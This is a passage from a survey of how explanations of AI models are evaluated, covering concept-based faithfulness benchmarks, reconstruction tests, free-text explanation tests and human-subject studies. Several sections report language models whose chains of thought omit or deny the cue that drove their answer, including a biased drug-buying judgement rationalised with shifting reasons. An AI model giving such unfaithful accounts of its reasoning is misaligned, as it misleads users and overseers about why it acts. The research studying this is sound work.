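Human checkers found 94% of the intended concept values in the generated texts overall, but only 85% in the CV dataset. GPT-4o writes the two texts in each pair separately, so they can also differ in wording that has nothing to do with the concept. On the nurse interviews, Llama's output changed by almost the same amount whichever of the seven concepts changed (0.21 to 0.23 on the researchers' scale), as would be expected if the rewording caused most of the change. No method scored above 0.56 on order there, perhaps because the effects were nearly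 equal. Generating pairs with different wording but identical concepts would show how much of each effect comes from rewording.

### Ranking concepts for a whole dataset

Toker and colleagues also checked how well each method ranked the concepts by their average effect across a dataset. The best matching method put 78% to 88% of pairs of concepts in the right order, depending on the dataset. ConceptSHAP ordered 33% to 45% of pairs correctly, below the 50% expected from a random ranking. But it measures how much a concept contributes to accuracy, and a concept can change the output a lot without making it more accurate. The test also covered only three models and seven or eight concepts per dataset, so each percentage is based on few comparisons.

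The measured effects are informative even without an explanation to score. The researchers report that GPT-4o and Llama respond less to race, gender and age than the trained models do, and think later safety training is the likely reason. The figures only partly support this. In the nurse interviews, GPT-4o responded more to race than any other model, and Llama responded weakly to everything. Neither model had seen the generated training data, in which these traits help to predict the label, so we would expect a weaker response even without safety training.

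### Rebuilding the output from the explanation

CEBaB and LIBERTy need named concepts that someone can change. Many methods for image classifiers find their own concepts, which may not have names or labelled examples. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) instead tests whether the explanation contains enough information to rebuild the model's output. The test doesn't change any concept, so it measures reconstruction rather than causal effects.

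These explanations give the strength of each concept in an image and the importance of each concept for a label. The formula that turns them back into an output is called a surrogate. Kumar and Ahuja use the simplest one, which multiplies each strength by its importance and adds up the results:

$$\hat y_i=\sum_k \alpha_{ik}\,s_{ik}(x)$$

Here $\hat y_i$ is the rebuilt score for label $i$, $\alpha_{ik}$ is the importance of concept $k$, and $s_{ik}(x)$ is its strength in image $x$. They apply this to the network's last layer, which computes its scores as weighted sums, so the layer's own weights are a perfect explanation. Their measure, SURF, compares the rebuilt outputs with the real ones across all labels.

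Earlier measures used more complicated surrogates. The surrogate in ConceptSHAP's completeness score relies on an additional network, here with about a million parameters. Another method, ICE, also rebuilt the activations, but without such a network. Neither measure used the importances, and both covered only the predicted or correct label.

To compare the measures, Kumar and Ahuja started with the perfect explanation and replaced parts of it with random numbers. The first three rows show how often the rebuilt output had the same top label as the model:

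| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP's surrogate | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| ICE's surrogate | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| SURF's surrogate | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |
| SURF's probability error (0 is perfect, 1 is worst) | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

ICE's surrogate could not detect random importances. ConceptSHAP's surrogate scored a random explanation far above a perfect one, probably because its additional network had learned to classify the images from random concepts. The perfect explanation scored 9%, which suggests that this network sometimes trained badly, so the design may not be the only problem. The third row shows that agreement on the top label is also a poor measure with any surrogate.

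They then tested seven methods on a network that recognises about a hundred kinds of object, with five concepts per label:

| Method | Same top label | Probability error |
|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.93 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 0.88 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.88 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.63 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.43 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.38 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.20 |

Even the best explanation put 20% of the probability on the wrong labels. CRAFT usually got the top label right, yet its probability error was the same as that of random numbers. For a model that estimates people's ages, a sparse autoencoder's explanation differed from the model's estimate by an average of 3.7 years.

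Other developers had tested their methods by deleting concepts. Kumar and Ahuja reject those tests because a deletion may be incomplete or, as with deleted words, create unfamiliar inputs. HU-MCD's developers had used such a test to claim that it was more faithful than MCD. On SURF, HU-MCD did better with few concepts per label, but MCD did better with more.

SURF may underrate some methods. Nobody designed ConceptSHAP's importances, for instance, to be weights in a sum, so a method could score poorly for getting the scale wrong, like explanation B in the restaurant example. Scale can't account for all the error, though, because the rank correlation between the rebuilt and real scores was also low (0.37 at best, where 1 is perfect).

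Most of the methods also find the concepts for a label using only images with that label. Kumar and Ahuja think this is one of the main reasons for the errors, because SURF applies the concepts for "boat" to pictures of pianos as well. This may not matter to someone who only wants to know why a picture of a boat got the label "boat". A good SURF score doesn't show that people would name the concepts correctly, because the calculation doesn't involve names.

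### The pictures that define a concept

When people supply the concepts, the explanation depends on the labelled pictures they use, called the probe dataset. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues explained the same scene classifier with two probe datasets. The main concepts for "hockey arena" included grandstand, goal and ice rink with one dataset, but were plaything and road with the other.

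The collections' different vocabularies were only part of the problem. A method that names individual neurons gave very different names to 60 of 123 neurons, calling one "pool table" with the first collection and "horse" with the second. For 32 concepts found in both collections, each concept's two TCAV vectors pointed in almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1, though each vector recognised its concept well within its own collection.

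Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data. This should make the explanation more relevant, but it doesn't show which of two conflicting explanations is right. Editing the grandstand out of pictures of hockey arenas and measuring the change in the model's output would be a more direct test.

They also found that many concepts are harder for a network to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. On a precision score adjusted for how common each label is, the median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. One method explained "bathroom" by toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which scored lower than "bathroom". If a network can't reliably detect a bathtub, it is unlikely to recognise bathrooms by first finding one.

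The comparison somewhat favours the scenes, because a whole network was trained to recognise them, while each concept got only a simple linear classifier on top of an existing network. A network might also use part of a concept, such as the white curved edges of a bathtub, without being able to identify bathtubs in general, in which case an explanation that cites bathtubs would be imprecise but not baseless.

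### How many concepts people can use

Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people to mark which concepts were present in each of ten photographs and then guess which of four scenes the model had predicted. Some people saw ten example images for each scene instead of concepts.

| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Correct predictions | Median time per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
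| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example images | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

For the concept explanations, each prediction in the table is the scene that scored highest given the concepts a person had marked. The researchers used only photographs for which correct marks would have given the model's answer, so the errors came from people missing concepts or marking ones that weren't there. The concepts gave little advantage over example images and took longer to use.

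Most people (82%) preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% preferred 64. The researchers therefore recommend a limit of 32, while some existing methods use hundreds. The limit is based mostly on preference, because nobody did the recognition task with more than 32 concepts, and predictions were about as accurate with 32 as with 8.

### Why these scores cannot rank concepts above highlights

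None of these studies scores token highlights on the same scale as concepts, so none can show that concepts are more faithful. Toker and colleagues state that their benchmark leaves out token-level explanations. Wu and colleagues use a version of Integrated Gradients to show which words affect a concept inside their second model, but only as an illustration.

CEBaB could allow a partial comparison of SHAP scores with measured effects. It has 1,291 pairs of reviews in which one praises the food and the other doesn't mention it. If SHAP gave "excellent" a score of 0.7 and "lobster" 0.2, one could treat the sum as a prediction that removing the praise for the food would lower the rating by 0.9, and compare that with the measured change. Someone would have to decide which words are about food. Edits that turn good food bad would be harder to include, because "terrible" isn't in the original review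 and so has no score.

A reconstruction test like SURF wouldn't help. Kumar and Ahuja point out that many attribution methods don't specify a surrogate. For SHAP and Integrated Gradients, the obvious surrogate adds the scores to the baseline output. Completeness guarantees that this sum equals the model's output, so both methods would get a perfect result even when they highlighted different words.

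## Free-text explanations, tested by editing the input

A language model can explain its answer in ordinary sentences, which can name an absent feature, a sarcastic tone or a fact about the world without anyone listing concepts first. The explanation may still be wrong about why the model gave that answer. Most tests for this edit the input in a way that alters the answer, then check whether the explanation mentions what was changed.

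### Explaining before or after the answer

A model can write its explanation before or after it chooses an answer. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) compared four arrangements, all trained on human-written explanations. In one, a model picks an answer and then explains it. In another, one model writes an explanation, and a second reads it along with the input before choosing an answer. A third arrangement writes an explanation for every possible answer, then picks the answer that looks most likely given the explanation written for it.

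Newer models can explain themselves without this training. A prompt such as "Let's think step by step" is enough to produce a chain of thought, and reasoning models write one routinely. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) points out that the chain of thought can contain things the final reply leaves out, so one answer may come with two different explanations.

An explanation can influence the answer only if the model writes it first, because its tokens then become part of the input for the tokens that follow. Even so, something the text never mentions may have led the model to write that explanation and not another.

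### Facts that the question leaves out

Commonsense questions often depend on unstated facts, as in the earlier example of the race track and the yard. One asks what would not be true of a basketball that has a hole in it but has kept its shape. The options are "punctured", "popular in America", "full of air", "gone" and "round". The correct answer is "full of air". A highlight could mark "hole" and "full of air". The written explanation, "Air cannot stay in any object that has a hole in it", supplies the fact that connects them.

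The example comes from Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, who found that many written explanations add nothing of the kind. They compared two collections of human-written explanations for the same questions. On a sample of 120 questions, raters found useful background knowledge in 85.8% of the explanations from ECQA, the more carefully made collection, but in only 30.0% of those from CoS-E. The researchers also sorted 1,221 CoS-E explanations by hand:

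| | Gives away the answer | Does not give away the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Adds background knowledge | 6.7% | 4.8% |
| Adds no background knowledge | 44.8% | 43.7% |

The basketball explanation belongs to the smallest group. A more typical explanation, for a question about where to find a cheap book, is "discount shop retail shop".

Explanations that give away the answer can still help a reader, but they make usefulness hard to measure. If a second model answers better after reading an explanation, it may have found the answer there. ECQA's explanations have this problem too. People who saw the explanation and the options but not the question picked the correct answer 78% of the time.

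Sun and colleagues compared human-written explanations from two datasets, ECQA and CoS-E, with sentences that merely joined the question to its answer. Raters preferred the ECQA explanation in 73% of cases. For CoS-E, they rejected both the explanation and the joined sentence 92% of the time. Explanations written by a language model, T5, were less useful to people than human-written ones.

### Measuring what an explanation adds

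Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, turned this comparison into an automatic score. They start with a "vacuous" sentence $b$ that joins the question to the answer, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They then train two models to predict the answer. One, $g'$, reads only the vacuous sentence, and the other, $g$, also reads the explanation $r$. For an input $x$ and an answer $y$, the score is

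$$\text{REV}(x,y,r)=\log g[r,b](y)-\log g'[b](y)$$

where $g[\cdot](y)$ is the probability that the model gives to $y$. If the explanation raises this probability from 0.4 to 0.8, the score is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. An explanation that adds nothing scores about zero, and one that points to a different answer scores below zero.

REV gave the vacuous sentences low scores, while two older measures, which check only whether an explanation helps a model predict the answer, gave them high scores. On 230 questions, REV also ranked four sources of explanations in the same order as human raters did. Its scores for human-written explanations averaged 0.79 on ECQA and 0.24 on CoS-E, which fits what Sun and colleagues found.

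The score is limited because no probability can exceed 1. If $g'$ already gives the answer a probability of 0.9, even a perfect explanation can score only 0.11. This may happen often, because the vacuous sentence contains the answer. It could be one reason why human explanations averaged only 0.08 on e-SNLI. That dataset contains sentence pairs for the inference task on which Yu and colleagues tested LACOAT. Chen and colleagues attribute the low average to the explanations, many of which follow a template such as "A implies B".

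REV can't measure faithfulness because its scores come from $g$ and $g'$, which are T5 models separate from the model being explained. If a model chose "full of air" because that option is often correct in its training data, and then wrote the sentence about air and holes, the sentence would score just as well.

REV also doesn't measure whether an explanation is true, and it can give a high score to one that supports a wrong answer. GPT-3 answered 77% of one set of commonsense questions correctly and Google's LaMDA answered 59%, but their chains of thought had similar average REV scores (0.92 and 0.99). When Chen and colleagues added noise to a T5 model's input, the model gave more wrong answers, but moderate noise did not lower the REV score, because the model wrote plausible support for its mistakes.

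### Inserting a word and looking for it in the explanation

Atanasova and colleagues tested the model by editing its input. In one example from e-SNLI, the first sentence describes a man in a black suit playing in a symphony orchestra, and the second is "A tall person in a suit". The model correctly answered "neutral", since the man may or may not be tall. When they changed "a suit" to "a blue suit", the model answered "contradiction". Its new explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention the colour.

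To find such words, they trained an editor in the style of MiCE, but allowed it only to insert text. It tried four insertions at each of four random positions. They also tried the same number of random adjectives and adverbs. An explanation failed if the insertion changed the answer and none of the inserted words appeared in the new explanation. The ranges below cover the four arrangements, with the editor's words and the random ones combined:

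| Task | Answer changed | Explanation omitted the insertion, when the answer changed | Failures among all examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (e-SNLI) | 61–67% | 49–58% | 31–37% |
| Commonsense questions (CoS-E) | 57–67% | 82–88% | 49–59% |
| Finding the nonsensical sentence (ComVE) | 58–63% | 74–84% | 43–52% |

No arrangement was consistently the most faithful. Models that wrote the explanation without first being given an answer were slightly less faithful in most comparisons.

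These percentages don't estimate how many explanations are unfaithful overall. The test counts an example as a failure if any attempted insertion exposes an unfaithful explanation, so more attempts would probably find more failures. An inserted word may also change the answer by making the model rely on another part of the text. Atanasova and colleagues think this is rare but didn't test it. An explanation can also pass too easily, because it only has to contain the inserted word, not give it as a reason.

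Their second test builds a new input from the explanation. One model answered "neutral" and explained that people who are talking aren't necessarily having a chat. Given only "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it answered that the second followed from the first. If the stated reason had been enough to produce the original answer, the model should have answered "neutral" again. Between 8% and 40% of explanations failed this test, depending on the model and the task.

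### Hidden cues in the prompt

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) showed that chains of thought could also omit the cause of an answer. They tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on 13 kinds of multiple-choice question, using two cues. One was to reorder the options in the worked examples so that the correct answer was always "(A)", and the other was to add a remark in which the user suggested a randomly chosen answer.

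When the cue pointed to a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 36%, almost entirely because the models chose that answer. Only one of the 426 explanations the researchers read for such answers mentioned the cue.

In one case, Claude had to judge whether a sentence about the footballer Wayne Rooney shooting "from outside the eighteen" was plausible. Without the cue, it wrote that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of football, and answered correctly. With the cue, it wrote that the phrase probably referred to American football or golf, and answered "implausible". Being able to bring in outside information made the basketball explanation helpful, but here it let the model justify a wrong answer with a false claim.

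The cause of the error was in the input. A highlight could have marked the user's remark, which the explanation left out. The "(A)" pattern would be harder to highlight because it runs through several worked examples.

Turpin and colleagues also tested explanations by changing details that they cited. When asked which of two people was trying to buy drugs, GPT-3.5 chose the Black man, and its explanation cited his asking about prices. When the researchers swapped the two people's actions, it still chose him, but its explanation now cited his fidgeting with his pockets.

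They give three reasons to expect such results. Training doesn't directly reward models for reporting the causes of their answers. The human explanations in the training data are often incomplete or self-serving. Training on human ratings may also favour explanations that merely look good.

An explanation that omits a cause isn't always false, since any short explanation leaves out most causes. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint. Denying that there was a hint is harder to excuse. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier tests in which reasoning models wrote that they saw no hint in a question, although the hint had affected their answers.

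### Comparing what a model cites with what moves its answer

Checking for a single inserted word gives a yes-or-no result. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) instead compares all the main concepts in a question. GPT-4o lists the concepts, then rewrites the question to remove or change one at a time. The model being tested answers each version 50 times.

The effect of a concept $C$ is the average difference between the answers to the original question $x$ and to each of the $n$ edited versions $x'$:

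$$\text{CE}(x,C)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x'}D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(P(Y\mid x')\,\Vert\,P(Y\mid x)\bigr)$$

$P(Y\mid x)$ is how often the model gives each answer. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, is zero when the two sets of frequencies match and grows as they differ more. Matton and colleagues also measure how often the explanations present the concept as a reason. Faithfulness is the correlation between this rate and the divergence across concepts, so it is high when the explanations mostly cite the concepts that most affect the answers.

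One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man checks the oven. The model has to pick which man is "generally incompetent" or answer "undetermined".

| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: cited | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: cited | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: effect | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
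| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% | 0.03 | 55% |
| The event they signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% | 0.03 | 10% |
| Faithfulness | 0.72 | | −0.34 | | 0.45 | |

All three models nearly always answered "undetermined", and the two GPT models gave the question's ambiguity as the reason. When the researchers removed the information about the men's wealth, the question was just as ambiguous, but both GPT models often picked the man who had asked for help. Matton and colleagues conclude that safety training had made the models avoid judging people by their wealth, and that the explanations hid this.

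Claude's score of 0.45 means little here because none of the edits had much effect on its answers, so an explanation had little to get right or wrong. The statistical method also pulls each question's score towards the average for the dataset, because a correlation over three concepts is unreliable by itself.

Over 30 questions about social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical exam questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so this isn't good evidence that the oldest model was the most faithful. The individual cases are more useful to a developer. In one medical question, the patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer (0.32), but no explanation cited it, while all of them cited her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07.

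### Predicting what newer models will do

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that the older tests are becoming less useful. Tests with hidden cues work only while the cues change the models' answers, and random insertions produce unnatural text. Their test instead measures whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer to a similar question.

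They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most described people from existing datasets, such as patients who might have heart disease, and the two descriptions in a pair differed in at most two details. Five language models, some of them also among the 18, acted as observers. Each saw the model's first answer and predicted the second, once with the explanation and once without it. If $A$ is the observers' accuracy, the score is

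$$\text{NSG}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

This is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the score is 30%.

Every model's explanations helped, with scores from 11% to 37%. Scores also varied by subject, from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer twice, but this explained only a minority of those errors for the two models checked.

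Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve.

A helpful explanation might just be a sensible argument for the answer, with no special connection to the model. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer:

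| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations scored higher in every family, which suggests that they contain some information about the particular model. But the borrowed explanations scored 88% to 95% as high. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from arguments that any capable model could have written, which makes a high score weaker evidence of self-knowledge.

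In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten models from the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families explain their classifications by editing the input. Each model classified a text, made a small edit meant to reverse its answer, and then classified the edited text as if it were new. Each doubling in model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points.

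Larger models may have more information about their own decisions, or they may just be better at writing and recognising clearly negative film reviews. Having each model classify edits written by another would help separate these explanations.

One comparison in the study is less open to this objection. Asking models to state the key reasons for their answer before editing made the edits smaller and more plausible, since they more closely matched the words that people had marked as important. But the edits also reversed the answer less often, which made them less faithful.

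### Feeding highlights into the text generator

If written explanations omit what mattered, one remedy is to give the writer a highlight to work from. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework*, do this with a method called G-Tex:

1. They train a model to give answers without explanations.
2. They use its attention weights to find the most important tokens, pairs of tokens, or pairs of longer spans in the input.
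3. They connect these tokens in a graph.
4. They add a layer to a second model that passes information between connected tokens, and train this model to produce both an answer and an explanation.

They then inserted random adjectives, as Atanasova and colleagues had done, and counted the explanations that didn't mention them. The table shows results for T5 with the type of highlight that worked best on each task. The first column of figures can be calculated from the other two.

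| Task and method | Answer changed | Insertion omitted, when the answer changed | Failures among all examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, no highlights | 37% | 47.7% | 17.7% |
| Inference, G-Tex with spans | 30% | 33.3% | 10.1% |
| Nonsensical sentence, no highlights | 75% | 92.4% | 69.0% |
| Nonsensical sentence, G-Tex with tokens | 63% | 90.5% | 57.5% |

On the inference task, the explanations mentioned the inserted word more often. On the other task, the failure rate fell by 11.5 points, mainly because the insertions changed fewer answers. When an answer changed, the explanation still omitted the inserted word about nine times in ten. The other two types of highlight raised the overall failure rate on that task to over 76%.

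The link to the model's computation is also weaker than the design suggests. The highlights come from the first model, but the second produces the answer and the explanation, and it may rely on different words. Yuan and colleagues chose attention weights because earlier work had found them more faithful than other highlights on similar tasks, but they didn't compare other attribution methods within G-Tex.

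The graph contains only input tokens. For the basketball question, it could steer the explanation towards "hole", but the claim that air escapes through holes would still come from ordinary text generation. The method does not ensure that this claim reflects how the model reached its answer.

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) uses attribution to check explanations instead. It compares the input tokens that contributed to the answer with those that contributed to the explanation, assuming the two should match if the explanation is faithful. But "hole" could contribute strongly to both even if the model never used the fact about air.

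One could test highlights in the same way as written explanations by adding up SHAP scores for each concept, as suggested earlier for CEBaB, and correlating the totals with the effects that Matton and colleagues measured. For the bake-sale question, this would show whether a highlight gives more weight to the men's wealth than GPT-4o's explanations did.

Like the insertion tests and the concept edits, that comparison would cover only what the input contains. The sentence about air needs a different test, because the question contains no corresponding word to change. Researchers would have to look for the fact in the model's hidden activations and alter it there, as they did with Texas and California.

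## Whether people understand or predict models better

Some studies measure which explanations people prefer. Others measure how accurately people do a task, such as predicting the model's next output or finding a flaw in the model. The ratings of LACOAT's clusters measured preference, while the surveys on planted trojans measured performance.

### Liking an explanation and learning from it

Sun reports that people generally found written explanations from G-Tex less redundant and more helpful than the alternatives. The same was true of CLUE, a related method that explains why a fact-checking model is unsure by pointing to agreements and conflicts in its input. In another study, people used evidence and written explanations to check a model's verdicts on factual claims, and they generally considered the evidence the most reliable source. This finding concerns what people trust, so it doesn't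 show whether the evidence improved their decisions. The evidence was also part of the model's input and didn't highlight what the model had relied on.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, collected both ratings and test scores from 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Their models classified film reviews as positive or negative, and predicted from census-style records whether a person earned over $50,000. Each test used one dataset and one type of explanation, and included two tasks:

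- **Forward simulation:** they studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for new inputs. They went back to the same 16 examples, now with explanations, and predicted the same new inputs again.
- **Counterfactual simulation:** they saw an input, the model's prediction and an edited version of the input, and predicted the output for the edited version. They then did this again with an explanation of the original prediction.

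Students never saw an explanation for an input when they had to predict the model's output on it, because the explanation could reveal the answer. LIME's explanations, for example, included the model's predicted probability. The model was right on half of the inputs, so a student who always guessed the true label would score 50% in the forward task.

The study covered four kinds of explanation besides LIME. Anchor gives a rule under which the prediction rarely changes. The prototype method is itself a classifier, and shows the stored example most similar to the input. The decision-boundary method shows a series of edits that changes the prediction. The composite combines LIME and the other three methods. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals, and the average rating out of 7.

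| Explanation | Reviews: change | Reviews: rating | Income: change | Income: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 (±9.6) | 4.78 | +11.3 (±8.8) | 5.36 |
| Anchor | +1.7 (±9.4) | 3.86 | +5.0 (±8.6) | 4.99 |
| Prototype | +3.7 (±9.7) | 4.45 | +1.7 (±10.1) | 4.20 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 (±13.3) | 3.85 | +5.3 (±10.1) | 4.61 |
| Composite | +3.8 (±11.1) | 4.47 | +0.3 (±10.3) | 5.10 |

Students rated LIME highest for film reviews, where it raised their accuracy by only one point. In the counterfactual task, a student's rating of an explanation didn't predict whether that student got the answer right, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a small relationship.

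LIME's gain on the income records was statistically significant. When the researchers grouped the same responses by task instead, prototypes gave a significant gain of 9.5 points in counterfactual simulation. These were the only two significant results among 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one. The students always did each task first without explanations, so practice could account for part of any gain.

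LIME may have done better on the income records because every record has the same fields. A student who learns that education raises the prediction for one person can apply that to the next, whereas a high score for "funny" in one review helps only with other reviews that contain the word.

One film review shows how the limits of input attribution can affect such a test. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive. The edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the prediction turned negative. LIME gave every word it listed a weight below 0.04, so its weights gave no sign that the edit would matter. It also had no way to score "devoid", which wasn't in the original. The decision-boundary method named words missing from the review, but they were "sappy", "link" and "unique", which were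 little help in predicting the effect of "devoid". Only 7 of the 13 answers given with explanations were right.

### Heatmaps for wolves, leaves and foxes

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger test of heatmaps, with 1,150 people recruited online. They assigned each explanation to a separate group, which avoids the problem of practice. In each of three sessions, people studied photographs with the model's predictions and heatmaps, then predicted the model's output for new photographs without heatmaps.

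The three tasks used different classifiers. The first told wolves from huskies mainly by the background, such as snow. The second classified leaves in a way non-experts would find hard to work out. The third told red foxes from kit foxes, and it had misclassified half of the photographs used in the task. After the researchers removed uncooperative participants, each task had 240 people in eight groups of 30.

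Averaged over the sessions, people without explanations correctly predicted 61.6% of the wolf classifier's outputs. Integrated Gradients raised this to 71.1%, and Grad-CAM, which builds its heatmap from a late layer of the network, raised it to 82.5%. People shown a map of visually striking regions unrelated to the model scored 58.6%, so the heatmaps' benefit didn't come simply from having something extra to look at.

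Heatmaps also helped with leaves, raising accuracy from 75.2% to between 79.6% and 85.0%. They made no real difference with foxes, where people scored 59.9% without explanations and 60.0% with the best heatmap.

Standard measures of faithfulness did not predict which heatmaps would help or when. The complexity of a heatmap and people's difficulty identifying the important feature in the highlighted region predicted failure better. *Sparks of Explainability* suggests two possible reasons why heatmaps fail in complex cases. The heatmaps may not show what the model detects in a region, or the model may use strategies that people don't share. If the second reason is right, a larger explanation vocabulary may not be enough.

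### How CRAFT finds concepts

Fel, Picard and colleagues, in *CRAFT*, tried to supply the missing information about what the model detects. Their method finds concepts in an image classifier without anyone having to name them first:

1. It collects images that the model gives a certain label, including the ones it gets wrong, and cuts them into crops.
2. It runs the crops through part of the network and puts their activations in a table $A$, with one row per crop. None of the activations can be negative.
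3. It approximates this table as the product of two smaller tables that also contain no negative numbers:

$$\min_{U\ge 0,\;W\ge 0}\tfrac12\lVert A-UW^{\top}\rVert_F^2$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction for one concept, and each row of $U$ lists how much of each concept a crop contains. A crop might be two parts snow and one part fur. Because no entry in either matrix is negative, one concept can't cancel another in the sum. People interpret a concept by looking at the crops that contain the most of it. If these crops look like a mixture of concepts, CRAFT takes the top 10% of them and repeats the procedure at an earlier layer.

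To measure importance, CRAFT multiplies each amount in $U$ by a random number between 0 and 1, and records how much the output varies. If $M$ holds the random numbers, $h$ is the rest of the network and $M_{\sim i}$ means all the random numbers except those for concept $i$, the importance of concept $i$ is

$$S_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}_{M_i}(Y\mid M_{\sim i})\bigr]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)},\qquad Y=h\bigl((U\odot M)W^{\top}\bigr)$$

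This is the concept's total Sobol index, which includes effects it has only in combination with other concepts. CRAFT can also make a heatmap for each concept by attributing the amount of that concept, rather than the label's score, to the pixels.

A network classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. The two concepts that CRAFT identified as most influential looked like dirt and ski pants, which people often wear when they shovel snow. An ordinary heatmap could mark the astronaut's legs, but it couldn't show the connection to ski pants.

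In CRAFT, a concept absent from an image still can't affect that image's importance calculation, much as "refund" couldn't affect LIME's. The concept's amount is zero, and multiplying zero by a random number leaves it at zero.

### CRAFT against heatmaps

Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT on the same three tasks. They also tested ACE, the older method that finds concepts by cutting images into segments. These are the averages over the three sessions:

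| Explanation | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% | 58.7% |
| SmoothGrad (averages gradients over noisy copies) | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| ACE | 71.0% | 78.6% | 47.0% |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 84.8% | 84.6% | 52.8% |
| CRAFT, concepts and their heatmaps | 94.5% | 86.1% | 52.2% |

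On wolves, CRAFT beat the best heatmap by 12 points. Without its heatmaps, its lead fell to about 2 points, so most of the advantage came from showing people both what the concepts were and where they appeared. On leaves, full CRAFT beat SmoothGrad by about one point. On foxes, people did worse with CRAFT than with no explanation.

The scores for heatmaps and for no explanation come from the earlier study by Colin and colleagues, so the comparison is with people tested at a different time. Colin and colleagues designed the test to allow such comparisons. Differences between the groups could easily explain a one-point gap but are unlikely to explain a 12-point gap.

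Fel and colleagues also asked 73 people to find the odd one out among five crops, four of which showed the same concept. Machine learning experts succeeded 70% of the time and non-experts 61%. Splitting concepts into smaller ones at an earlier layer raised these figures to 75% and 67%, though only the increase for non-experts was statistically significant. The results suggest that people can recognise the concepts, but the experiment didn't test whether they understand the classifier.

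### Splitting a heatmap by concept

Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) builds on a heatmap method that passes credit backwards through a network, from the output to the pixels. Each neuron divides its credit among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}R_j$$

Here $R_j$ is the credit of neuron $j$, $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of input $i$, and $z_j$ is the sum of the contributions. If two inputs contributed 3 and 1 and the neuron has 8 units of credit, they receive 6 and 2 units.

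CRP pauses this process at a chosen layer, keeps the credit of one channel, and sets the rest to zero. If the channel responds to fur, the result is a heatmap of how fur contributed to the label "dog". The heatmaps for all the channels in that layer add up to the ordinary heatmap. To show what a channel represents, CRP pairs each heatmap with example images in which the channel received the most credit. It uses these rather than the images that activate the channel most, because a channel can be highly active without contributing to the prediction.

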